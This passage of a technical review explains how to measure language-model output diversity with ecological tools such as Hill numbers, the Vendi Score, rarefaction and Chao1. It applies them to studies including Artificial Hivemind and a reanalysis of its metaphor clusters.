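For a hundred replies with ten different answers, this means that a model giving each answer ten times must score the same as one giving a single answer 91 times and the other nine once each. The Hill number of order 2 is 10 for the even model and 1.21 for the uneven one. Richness, the Hill number of order 0, is the only Hill number that is equal for both. A measure that counts evenness as part of diversity therefore can't satisfy both uniqueness and continuity.

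Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably to mean how much of the space of possible outputs a collection reaches (ecologists use "coverage" differently). This definition suits their examples, such as a chemist who wants candidate molecules from every region and loses nothing if some appear twice, but not a study of mode collapse. If gemma-3-4b ran long enough to produce every integer from 1 to 30 at least once, a measure that satisfied the axioms would give the same score to its outputs, which are nearly all 17, as to an even spread.

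An ecologist might also dispute the counterexample against RKE and Leinster-Cobbold diversity. In it, three points lie on a circle, with the second 1.1 radians from the first and the third another 0.4 radians along. Moving the second point onto the third creates a duplicate but also takes the second point further from the first. RKE rises from 0.564 to 0.584, and the Leinster-Cobbold diversity of order 2 rises from 1.53 to 1.70. A rise towards 2 is easy to defend, because the second point used to lie between the other two and the move leaves two clearly separate types.

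### Embedding models and kernel width

An effective number is supposed to count wholly distinct types, which requires unrelated outputs to have a similarity of 0, but embeddings often give them a higher one. If unrelated answers have a cosine similarity of 0.25, the Leinster-Cobbold diversity can't exceed 4, however many answers a model gives. Embeddings can also give short factual answers a high similarity when they contradict each other. Two contradictory answers with a similarity of 0.91, the average that Hoche and colleagues found, would count as 1.05 types by the Leinster-Cobbold formula and 1.20 by the Vendi Score.

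Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how well 21 measures track variety, balance and disparity separately. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one component at a time. To vary variety, they used sentences from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics. To vary balance, they changed how evenly the sentences were spread across topics. To vary disparity, they took 50 topics from between 10 and 50 broader domains. A measure did well if it ranked the five collections correctly. They also ran the test on artificial vectors, without an embedding model.

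Six measures did well on all three components with artificial vectors, but none did with real text. The best measure on real text was Graph Entropy, which is computed on a network built from the embeddings. Its average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean pairwise distance did worse than the Vendi Score and RKE on every component, and Su and colleagues advise against it. One likely reason is that it levels off, as the Gini-Simpson index does. With equally common, unrelated topics, it rises only from about 0.90 for 10 topics to 0.98 for 50, so a little noise can change which set of outputs ranks as more diverse. Converting it into a Leinster-Cobbold number of order 2 wouldn't help, because the conversion doesn't change the ranking.

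How well mean pairwise distance measures variety and balance depends partly on the embedding model. It was weak on both with MiniLM, the small model in the main test, and reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With E5, which is similar in size to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it was strong on balance but weak on variety. As expected, an embedding trained to capture writing style could not track differences in topic at all. The benchmark tests only whether a measure ranks large collections of sentences correctly. Claims about mode collapse usually concern how much diversity changes among a few replies to one prompt, and a measure can rank collections perfectly while misjudging the size of that change.

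The Vendi Score also depends on the input to the embedding model. In the study of 73 websites, it was 12.0 for images of the full pages and 16.3 for the shallowest crop, which kept only the top of each page.

Many researchers convert distance into similarity with a kernel, a function whose width sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The table shows how much the order-2 score for the 16 points in the square depends on the width when similarity equals exp(−distance/width).

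| Measure | Width | Four piles | Even grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leinster-Cobbold | 0.1 | 4.0 | 14.1 |
| Leinster-Cobbold | 2 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| Vendi Score | 0.1 | 4.0 | 15.9 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 2.02 | 1.85 |

With a narrow kernel, neighbouring grid points count as almost unrelated, and both measures rank the grid far above the piles. With a wide kernel, all points count as similar, and both measures make the same mistake as average distance. No width is correct in general, because the width sets how different two outputs must be to count as separate. Choosing a width is the same problem as choosing between a fine and a coarse grouping rule, and the same remedy applies. Srivastava notes that Hu and colleagues, in *Evaluating the diversity of AI-generated content with diversity profiles* (2026), recommend reporting diversity across scales as well as orders, which can be done by varying the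 kernel width.

A researcher can also calibrate the scale by scoring ten paraphrases of one answer, which should score close to 1, and ten unrelated answers, which should score close to 10. If they score 1.5 and 3, for example, then a model's score of 2.5 indicates much more variety than it would on a scale from 1 to 10.

Some researchers avoid embeddings or check them against another measure. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* also compares the sets of four-character sequences in each pair of replies, dividing the number of shared sequences by the number found in either reply. This needs no trained network and works in any language, but like other exact-match measures, it handles paraphrases poorly. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) place the replies one after another in the input of a base model and use the probabilities it assigns to their tokens.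 If the replies are alike, the later ones become easier to predict from the earlier ones. The method can detect any similarity in form or content that improves the base model's predictions, but the score then depends on the base model instead of an embedding model.

### Pictures of Vienna

In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, three geographers at the University of Vienna applied Leinster-Cobbold profiles to AI-generated pictures. They sent the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna." to OpenAI's image models 30 times each and identified the main landmark in every picture by hand. They based similarity on Wikidata, a public database that links each item to broader categories. The similarity of two landmarks is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of links on the shortest path between them. St. Stephen's Cathedral and Karlskirche, both churches,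 are three links apart, so their similarity is 0.25. The cathedral and the State Opera are four links apart, which gives 0.20.

GPT Image 1 was the least diverse model at every order, whether or not similarity is taken into account. It showed the cathedral in 97% of its pictures and Karlskirche in the rest. The Hill number of order 2 for these shares is 1.07, and accounting for similarity reduces this only to 1.05, because there was little diversity to begin with.

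Taking similarity into account changed which model ranked as the most diverse. The oldest model, DALL·E 2, had the highest Hill numbers at orders above about 1, but the newest, GPT Image 1.5, had the highest Leinster-Cobbold numbers at orders above about 1.5. The geographers conclude that a measure that ignores similarity considerably overstates how diverse the models are.

Much of that overstatement comes from the similarity scale. No two landmarks in the study had a similarity below 0.20, so six equally common landmarks could score at most 6/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3.0, half their Hill number. The score would stay below 5 however many landmarks there were. If the geographers had set the similarity of the least similar pairs to 0, the gap between the two kinds of profile would have been much smaller. The change in ranking is also tentative, since only 20 of DALL·E 2's 30 pictures (67%) showed an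 identifiable landmark.

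## Sample size and the outputs never seen

A diversity score computed from a sample measures the diversity of those replies, which may differ greatly from the diversity of everything the model could produce. Many studies of output diversity use 10 or 16 replies per prompt. If a model gives each of S answers equally often, n draws contain S[1 − (1 − 1/S)^n] different answers on average.

| Equally common answers | Distinct answers in 16 draws | Distinct answers in 100 draws |
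|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 95.2 |

Sixteen draws are enough to detect severe collapse, because they easily distinguish a model with three answers from one with 100, but they are too few to rank diverse models. Averaged over many prompts, a model with 1,000 answers per prompt would appear only 7% richer than a model with 100. On a single prompt, sampling noise hides that difference, since all 16 replies differ in 28% of samples from the model with 100 answers.

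Uneven shares can even reverse a ranking of models by their number of different answers. The earlier model A gives one answer 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each, while model B gives three answers equally often. Although A has ten possible answers, 16 draws from it yield 2.3 different answers on average, compared with 3.0 from B. A's expected count first exceeds B's at the 26th draw. Some evaluators therefore draw far more samples, and the benchmark ModeBench uses 512 per problem.

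### Rarefaction to equal size

When two samples differ in size, the simplest remedy is to cut the larger one down to the size of the smaller, a method called rarefaction. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) recounts that the ecologist Howard Sanders proposed it in the 1960s and Daniel Simberloff later corrected it. Rarefaction doesn't require drawing the smaller samples, because their expected richness can be calculated directly. If a type occurs X times among n outputs, a random subset of m outputs misses it with probability C(n − X, m)/C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected richness of the subset is the sum, over all types, of one minus this probability.

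In an invented sample of 100 outputs, 20 types occur once, 10 occur twice and 5 occur 12 times each, which makes 35 types. Rarefied to 50 outputs, the sample has 22.5 types, and rarefied to 16 it has 10.6. The figure of 10.6 is the right one for comparing this model with one sampled only 16 times.

*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) extended the method from richness to Hill numbers of every order. All of them tend to rise with sample size, but a small sample underestimates the higher-order numbers less because they give less weight to rare types.

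### How much of the model a sample covers

Rarefaction makes samples comparable but does not show how incomplete they are. Coverage shows this by measuring the share of a model's output probability that belongs to types already in the sample. *On species richness and rarefaction* describes it as the probability that the next individual belongs to a species already found.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate sample coverage, the total probability of the types already seen, while breaking codes in the Second World War. Their estimate is 1 − f₁/n, where n is the number of outputs sampled and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. A type with probability p is absent from n outputs and then appears in the next one with probability p(1 − p)^n. It appears exactly once in n outputs with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same expression after dividing by n. Adding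 over all types shows that f₁/n estimates the chance that the next output is a new type.

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, used a more accurate version that also takes in f₂, the number of types seen twice:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂].

The estimated coverage of the invented sample is 1 − 0.2 × 1,980/2,000 = 0.802, so about one in five further outputs would be of a new type.

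The estimate needs no assumption about how the shares are distributed, but it is noisy in small samples. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proved that the mean squared error of the original version is at most about 0.608/n for n outputs, apart from terms that shrink faster. The typical error in the worst case is the square root of that, or about 0.08 for 100 outputs and 0.19 for 16.

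### A lower bound on the unseen types

Knowing that unseen types make up a fifth of a model's output doesn't tell us how many there are. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound from the same two counts. If f₀ is the number of unseen types, the expected counts are

- f₀: Σ(1 − p)^n
- f₁: nΣp(1 − p)^(n−1)
- f₂: [n(n − 1)/2]Σp²(1 − p)^(n−2)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σab)² ≤ Σa² × Σb², says that the square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two. Rearranging gives

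f₀ ≥ [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂).

In the invented sample, this comes to 0.99 × 400/20 = 19.8 unseen types. Adding them to the 35 observed gives the Chao1 estimate of richness, 54.8. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (2017) describes how a bound for estimating population size from repeated captures led to a family of such methods.

The inequality becomes an equality when all types are equally common, but Chao1 can be far too low when they aren't. There is no corresponding upper bound. Suppose one model divides 1% of its output evenly among ten rare answers, and another divides 1% among ten thousand. A hundred draws from either model will contain about one rare answer, so samples of that size can't distinguish the two. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) makes the general point that many different communities fit the same sample, so any extrapolation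 to total richness relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Chao and colleagues consider extrapolated richness reliable only up to about double or triple the original sample size.

Because these estimates depend on types seen once, they are very sensitive to grouping errors. If five of the 20 types seen once in the invented sample were really paraphrases of the five common answers, f₁ would be 15 and the estimated number of unseen types would fall from 19.8 to 11.1. Five grouping errors in 100 outputs would therefore have nearly doubled the estimate. Microbiologists have the same problem with DNA sequencing errors, which add species to the data that don't exist. Chiu and Chao, in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, correct for this by replacing the observed number of singletons with an estimate.

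*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good-Turing and Chao1 to material that language models generate for benchmark tasks, grouping items by the words they share. With a coarse grouping rule, Chao1 estimates about 191 types for the fact-checking benchmark HoVer and about 550 for the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. The paper treats its estimates of the unseen share as upper bounds because grouping by shared words leaves many paraphrases in separate groups.

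### Why equal sample sizes can hide a gap

If one model has 10 equally common answers and another has 100, sixteen draws from each will contain, on average, 8.1 distinct answers from the first and 14.9 from the second. The tenfold difference appears as a ratio of 1.8 because the draws include about 81% of the first model's answers but only about 15% of the second's.

Chao and Jost propose rarefying to equal coverage instead. Reaching a coverage of 0.5 takes about 7 draws from the first model and 69 from the second. The samples then contain 5 and 50 types, which gives the correct ratio of 10. Unlike richness at a fixed sample size, richness at a fixed coverage satisfies the replication principle.

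Chao and Jost demonstrated the difference on beetles from two tropical sites. The biologist Daniel Janzen had caught 976 beetles of 140 species in young forest and 237 beetles of 112 species in old forest. The raw counts make the young forest richer. Most of the other comparisons put the old forest ahead, by very different amounts:

| Basis of comparison | Old forest | Young forest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
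| All beetles caught | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| 10 beetles each | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| 237 beetles each | 112 | 70.2 | 1.60 |
| Coverage of 0.55 each | 58.6 | 22.9 | 2.56 |
| Coverage of 0.65 each | 112 | 31.3 | 3.58 |

With ten beetles from each forest, about the number of replies in many language model studies, the two sites look equally diverse. Comparing them at equal coverage shows a large difference, but the ratio between them still depends on the level of coverage, because the two communities also differ in evenness. The choice between equal size and equal coverage matters less when both samples are nearly complete. For birds in a woodland and a heath, where coverage exceeded 0.99 in both, the ratio was 1.55 at equal size and 1.73 at equal coverage.

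In independent simulations, Cao, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) also found that rarefaction, which compares samples at equal size, led to highly biased conclusions when communities had very different distributions of species. Equal sample sizes are still appropriate for some questions. For example, a user who will read ten suggestions wants to know how many different ones to expect among ten, whatever share of the model's repertoire they represent.

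### Counting matching pairs

At order 2, much of the difficulty goes away. Any two outputs in a sample are independent draws, so the fraction of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability Σp²: its average over repeated samples equals the true value, even for samples of two. If type i occurs Xᵢ times, the fraction is

Σ Xᵢ(Xᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

In the invented sample this gives 680/9,900 = 0.069 and an effective number of 14.6. The more obvious method, summing the squares of the observed shares, gives 0.078 and 12.8. It counts each output as matching itself, which makes the model look less diverse than it is.

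No formula gives an unbiased estimate of richness. The average of any estimate based on n draws is a polynomial in the shares, so it changes smoothly as they change. Richness jumps by one when a type's share goes from zero to one in a billion, which no polynomial can do. The collision probability is itself a polynomial, and such a rare type adds practically nothing to it.

The share of matching pairs is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability, but it can be noisy, and its inverse, the estimated effective number, is biased. Sixteen replies form 120 pairs. If a model has 100 equally common answers, only 1.2 of those pairs match on average, and when none match, the estimated effective number is infinite. Averaging the collision probability over many prompts before inverting it is therefore safer. The result gives extra weight to the prompts on which the model repeats itself most, so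 it isn't the average effective number per prompt.

The same reasoning applies to embedding dispersion, which averages the distances between different replies and so is an unbiased estimate of the model's Rao entropy. The earlier conversion of the Olmo 3 story scores also counted each reply's zero distance to itself, which gave effective numbers of 2.03 and 1.23 for the 16 replies. Converting the published dispersions of 0.54 and 0.20 directly gives estimates for the model of 2.17 and 1.25. The loss is then 42%, compared with 39% for the 16 replies.

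### Estimating the number of meanings

Research on detecting wrong answers has begun to use these ecological methods. Researchers usually estimate semantic entropy, the entropy of answers grouped by meaning, from about ten answers, which are often too few to include every meaning. If the frequencies of five meanings follow Zipf's law, a sample of ten misses one of them on average, and the entropy calculated from the observed shares is then too low.

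McCabe and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the semantic alphabet size, which is the number of different meanings a model can produce in reply to a question. Their hybrid estimator combines two estimates. The first divides the number of observed meanings by Good-Turing coverage, as Darroch and Ratcliff had suggested for counting species. This fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. The second is a soft count of groups computed from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. The hybrid takes the larger of the two, or the soft count alone if no two answers share a meaning.

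They then used the estimate to correct the entropy. The method scales down the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen meanings. It also gives extra weight to rare meanings in the sample, to account for similarly rare ones that the sample missed.

The test covered five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. McCabe and colleagues treated the semantic entropy of 100 answers, computed with the model's own probabilities, as the true value. With ten answers, the hybrid method had a smaller mean squared error than the uncorrected entropy in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, it reduced the error for Gemma-3-12B from 1.79 to 0.69. Even 100 answers can miss some meanings, so the reference value is slightly too low and the remaining error may be larger than it appears.

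The method fails when a very rare answer appears early. On three questions, Gemma-3-12B gave only two meanings in 100 answers, but both appeared among the first ten, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high. More generally, the formula mistakenly treats coverage as the fraction of meanings seen, whereas Good-Turing estimates the total probability of those meanings. The two are equal only if all meanings are equally common. For the invented sample of 100 outputs, dividing the 35 types seen by the coverage of 0.8 gives 43.8 types, while Chao1 gives 54.8, which is itself a lower bound.

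### Does the Vendi Score settle down?

The Vendi Score also depends on sample size. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. This extends a known result about Shannon entropy. When entropy is estimated from a large sample of n outputs of r types, the estimate is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) on average. With ten types and 100 outputs, the shortfall is 0.045, which lowers the effective number of types by about 4%.

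How long the Vendi Score keeps rising depends on the similarity function. In the earlier example, where every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.8, the score of order 1 has no limit at all, while order 2 quickly levels off:

| Outputs | Vendi Score, order 1 | Vendi Score, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 6.55 | 1.56 |

With cosine similarity, the Vendi score can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, so it must eventually level off. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, showed that the number of samples needed for this is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. On photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, for which similarity is exp(−distance²/2σ²) and the number of dimensions is in effect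 infinite, the score was still rising at 20,000. They saw the same pattern in paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries. Much larger samples are impractical because the computing time grows with the cube of the sample size.

The truncated Vendi Score keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, adds an equal share of the discarded total to each so that they again sum to 1, and takes the exponential of the entropy as usual. A sample size proportional to t is then enough for the score to converge with any kernel. With t set to 10,000, the score settled soon after 10,000 samples. However, the truncated score converges to a different quantity from the original, and that quantity depends on t, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same t.

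The order-2 score, RKE, needs no truncation. Ospanov and Farnia proved that it converges for every kernel, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At 95% confidence, their guarantee rules out no values of the score with fewer than about 118 samples, so it doesn't help with a handful of replies. But the pair method works here too. The average squared similarity over pairs of different outputs is an unbiased estimate of the inverse of the model's RKE. In the example above it gives 0.64, and so an RKE of 1.56, with two or more outputs.

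A Vendi Score of order 1 from 16 replies is therefore far from the model's true value. It can still support a comparison between models at the same sample size, but the measured difference between them may be wrong for the same reason that equal-sized beetle samples were misleading.

### Seventy million claims at equal coverage

The largest application of these methods to language models is *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which Dustin Wright and colleagues first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They wanted to know how many different claims about the world people would see if they asked a model about a topic in many ways. They tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics were 30 general ones, such as free speech, and 125 people and events from 12 countries.

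For each topic they filled in 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. This produced 1.7 million replies, which a language model split into 70 million claims. They grouped claims that entailed each other, comparing each one only with the six most similar earlier claims to save computing time. They then rarefied every model's claims on a topic to the lowest coverage that any model had reached, and measured diversity with the Hill number of order 1, which they call Hill-Shannon diversity.

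The baseline was the text of up to 40 web pages that Google returned for the topic's name. The models also ran with retrieval, in which software finds relevant web passages and adds them to the prompt.

- **Time.** Diversity rose with newer releases in every family except Qwen. The biggest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times GPT-4o's.
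- **Web search.** Every model was less diverse than the search results. GPT-5, the most diverse, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic against 3,110 for search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the models and so were less complete.
- **Retrieval.** Adding retrieved passages raised diversity by about 657 effective claims, from an average of 940 without them.
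- **Size.** Small models had about 219 more effective claims than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so converge on the same material.

Retrieval increased diversity more for some countries' topics than for others, and the United States was among the countries with the largest gains. Gains were larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across the country groups. When the researchers matched claims to Wikipedia, the models reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language edition for five of eight countries. They did not reflect the local-language edition significantly more for any country.

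The grouping was imperfect. A judge model rated the groups an average of 4.17 out of 5 for how much information their claims shared. It also found that 13.8% of the similar claims left outside a group belonged in it. Grouping by embedding similarity alone cut these misses to 0.4%, but the score for shared information fell to 3.48 because this method often grouped contradictory claims together.

Counting paraphrases of the same claim as different claims makes a model look more diverse and its sample less complete. The rankings would stay the same if this error affected all models equally. But newer models and human web pages may word the same claim in more ways, which would inflate their scores more.

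Wright and colleagues also computed the average cosine similarity between whole replies, which doesn't depend on the claim groups and so helps show which results are robust. By that measure, search was again more diverse than the models, and GPT-5 was again much more diverse than GPT-4o. But the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, as did most of the general rise over time. Embeddings of long replies are coarse and could easily miss real differences in content, but for now the evidence for those three findings comes only from the claim groups.

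The study also doesn't show how post-training affects diversity, because all 27 models were assistants and none was compared with the base model it came from. The upward trend is only from older assistants to newer ones. The researchers also didn't check whether the claims were true, so a model that invents facts would score well for diversity.

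## Diversity within one model and between models

When outputs come from several models or several prompts, a single diversity score combines the variety within each model or prompt with the variety between them. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that have the same 50 species in the same numbers. In the first forest, every small plot contains all 50 species. In the second, each plot contains only one species, but the species changes from plot to plot. The two forests are equally diverse overall, so a single score would not distinguish them.

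### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

Ecologists call the average diversity within a plot alpha, the diversity of all the plots pooled together gamma, and the variation between plots beta. The terms go back to the ecologist Robert Whittaker. For language models, either models or prompts can play the part of plots:

- If several models answer one prompt, alpha is the variety in one model's replies, averaged over the models. Gamma is the variety in all the replies together, and beta is how much the models differ.
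- If one model answers several prompts, alpha is the variety in its replies to a single prompt, averaged over the prompts. Gamma is the variety in everything it writes. Studies of alignment training measure similar quantities under the names "per-input" and "across-input" diversity.

In the second case, beta depends heavily on the prompts, because a recipe and a legal letter differ whichever model writes them. Beta is more informative about the model when the prompts ask for the same thing in different words.

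Alpha and beta matter to users in different ways. When asked for a random number, one gemma model nearly always gives 17 and another nearly always gives 15. Alpha is then about 1 and gamma about 2, so a user can get more variety by switching models. If each model gave varied answers but all the models drew on the same ones, switching would not help.

### Adding or multiplying

Ecologists have disagreed about whether gamma is the sum of alpha and beta or their product. Suppose two models each give 50 equally common answers and share none of them. Pooling their outputs in equal amounts gives 100 equally common answers.

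| Measure | Within each model | Pooled | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Shannon entropy | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Hill number, any order | 50 | 100 | 50 | 2 |

Although the two models share no outputs, pooling them raises the Gini-Simpson index by only 0.01, the largest increase possible here. Two outputs drawn from the pool come from the same model half the time, so the pooled collision probability is at least half the average within the models. That average is 0.02, so the pooled probability can't be lower than 0.01.

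If each model instead always gave the same answer, and the two models' answers differed, the index would be 0 within each model and 0.5 in the pool. This difference is 50 times as large as the first pair's, although these models are no more distinct. An additive beta based on the Gini-Simpson index therefore depends heavily on how diverse each model is.

The ratio of Hill numbers is 2 for both pairs. With equal samples from N models, the ratio ranges from 1, when all the models have the same distribution, to N, when they share no answers, so it can be read as an effective number of distinct models.

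Adding does work for entropy, since the difference of 0.69 is ln 2, and exponentiating it gives the ratio of 2. This difference is the mutual information between answers and models, which measures how much we can learn from an answer about which model gave it. Leinster uses mutual information and related quantities to describe how a large community divides into smaller ones.

Alpha of order 2 also has to be calculated by averaging the models' collision probabilities and taking the reciprocal, rather than by averaging their Hill numbers. Suppose one model always gives the same answer and another spreads its replies evenly over 100 other answers. Their Hill numbers are 1 and 100, which average 50.5, but the pool has an effective number of only 3.96 because half of its replies are the same answer. Dividing 3.96 by 50.5 gives 0.08, which wrongly implies that pooling reduced diversity. Averaging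 the collision probabilities gives 0.505, so alpha is 1.98 and the ratio is 2.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claims about diversity within and between models come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers started with 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. They used GPT-4o to select the 26,070 that allow many valid answers, and called this collection Infinity-Chat.

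Their main tests used 100 of these prompts, such as requests for a motto, a birthday message or a metaphor involving time. In a sample of 100 prompts, at least two of three judges considered 89 open-ended. But 19% of the individual judgments were that a prompt had fewer than three reasonable answers, so we should expect some repetition.

Jiang and colleagues collected 50 replies to each prompt from each of more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of them. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and compared replies by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

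A model's replies to the same prompt are usually similar. In 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between replies was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of replies from the whole collection.

Second, different models give similar replies. The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. The 50 most similar replies to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. In a plot of the metaphors about time, the replies appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

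Rewording the prompts made the replies only slightly less similar. The researchers wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts and collected 20 replies to every version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.82 for replies to the same wording and 0.78 for replies to different wordings.

They also tried sampling at temperature 2 with min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one. They reported that 61.2% of reply pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to address the problem in training, partly because users should not have to choose special sampling settings.

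### One river and many rare metaphors

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues tested these claims on new replies and on some of the original ones. They collected 50 new replies per topic from each of 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asking for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. The original team gave them replies from 43 models with downloadable weights, including 2,150 metaphors about time. These 43 models were not the same set as the 25 in the original plot.

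The plot had reduced each embedding to two dimensions, which in the new data hold only 25 to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and embedding model. Three clustering methods that kept far more dimensions found between 4 and 41 clusters per topic. On the original metaphors about time, the three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters.

The cluster counts depend on the method and its settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues took samples of 750 from the original replies, the size of their own collection for each topic, two of the methods found only one to three clusters. The counts are therefore weaker evidence than a direct reading of the metaphors.

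Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, recorded everything each reply compared time to. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies contained several metaphors.

| Time compared to | New replies (750) | Original replies (2,150) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

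In both collections, one metaphor dominates and many others appear rarely. The effective number of metaphors at order 1 is 6.23 for the new replies, but much of this comes from 132 replies that listed several options. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number is 1.86. Two of these replies picked at random would use the same metaphor about 73% of the time. The original replies have an effective number of 7.11, which falls to 2.05 when one model that answered with brainstorming lists is excluded.

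The reanalysis refutes the two-cluster description but suggests that the outputs are, if anything, more concentrated than that description implies, since two equally common metaphors would have an effective number of 2. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration, but they argue that the rarer metaphors matter because models already produce them, so a better prompt might make them more common without retraining.

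That argument is weaker for people who receive only one metaphor. Of the 37 metaphors in the new replies, 26 appeared only in lists, and five of the 15 models wrote such lists. Nobody tested whether each model has its own tail of rare metaphors. The effective numbers also depend on the grouping rule, since oceans and tides would count as rivers under a coarser one.

### Why "time" ranks at both ends

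Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that time is an unrepresentative topic. Within models, it had the lowest Rao entropy of the 12 topics (0.144), while food had the highest (0.254). But time was the second most diverse topic by effective rank, another measure computed from the same embeddings.

Rao's entropy with cosine distance is the total variance of the embeddings, or their average squared distance from the mean embedding. Effective rank measures how many directions that variance is spread over. To compute it, one subtracts the mean embedding, rescales the remaining variances to add up to 1, and then applies the formula for the Vendi Score of order 1. The rescaling removes all information about the total variance.

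In an invented example, every reply to one topic expresses the same idea, and small differences in wording spread a variance of 0.1 evenly over ten directions. Replies to a second topic vary in wording in the same way but are split evenly between two ideas, which adds a variance of 0.4 along an eleventh direction.

| Topic | Rao's entropy | Effective rank | Vendi Score, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
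| One idea | 0.1 | 10 | 1.74 |
| Two ideas | 0.5 | 2.61 | 3.23 |

Adding a second idea reduces the effective rank from 10 to 2.61, because most of the variance now lies along one direction. The Vendi Score rises instead, because it keeps the mean and therefore counts what the replies have in common as one large share.

Metaphors about time resemble the first topic. Most of them involve a river, and the small differences among them point in many directions. When Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 replies per topic by their main idea, time was the second least diverse topic, with an effective number of 1.63 ideas. This supports the ranking by Rao's entropy. When most of a model's replies share one idea, effective rank is a poor guide to how many ideas the model expresses.

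### What to compare similarity with

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a null distribution, the similarities one would expect if the claimed effect were absent. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of replies as their null, and such pairs nearly always answer different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 for these pairs, with one in 2,000 above 0.8.

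Replies can exceed 0.11 just by staying on topic, so they also looked at replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these replies by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15.

| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
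| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies share an idea. A pair labelled with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair labelled with different ideas only about 73% of the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example from Infinity-Chat. Two explanations of a linear graph had a similarity of 0.852 under a different embedding model, but three people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5 on average. The explanations contained incompatible definitions.

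Some of the effect remains under the stricter null. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 with min-p sampling, which is 1.9 times the figure for different clusters and 3.1 times the figure for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original null made it appear.

The size of the residual is uncertain, partly because it mixes comparisons within and between models. The 61.2% figure is for replies from the same model, but the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models. Replies from one model may share phrasing and length that make them more similar even when their ideas differ, which would exaggerate the residual.

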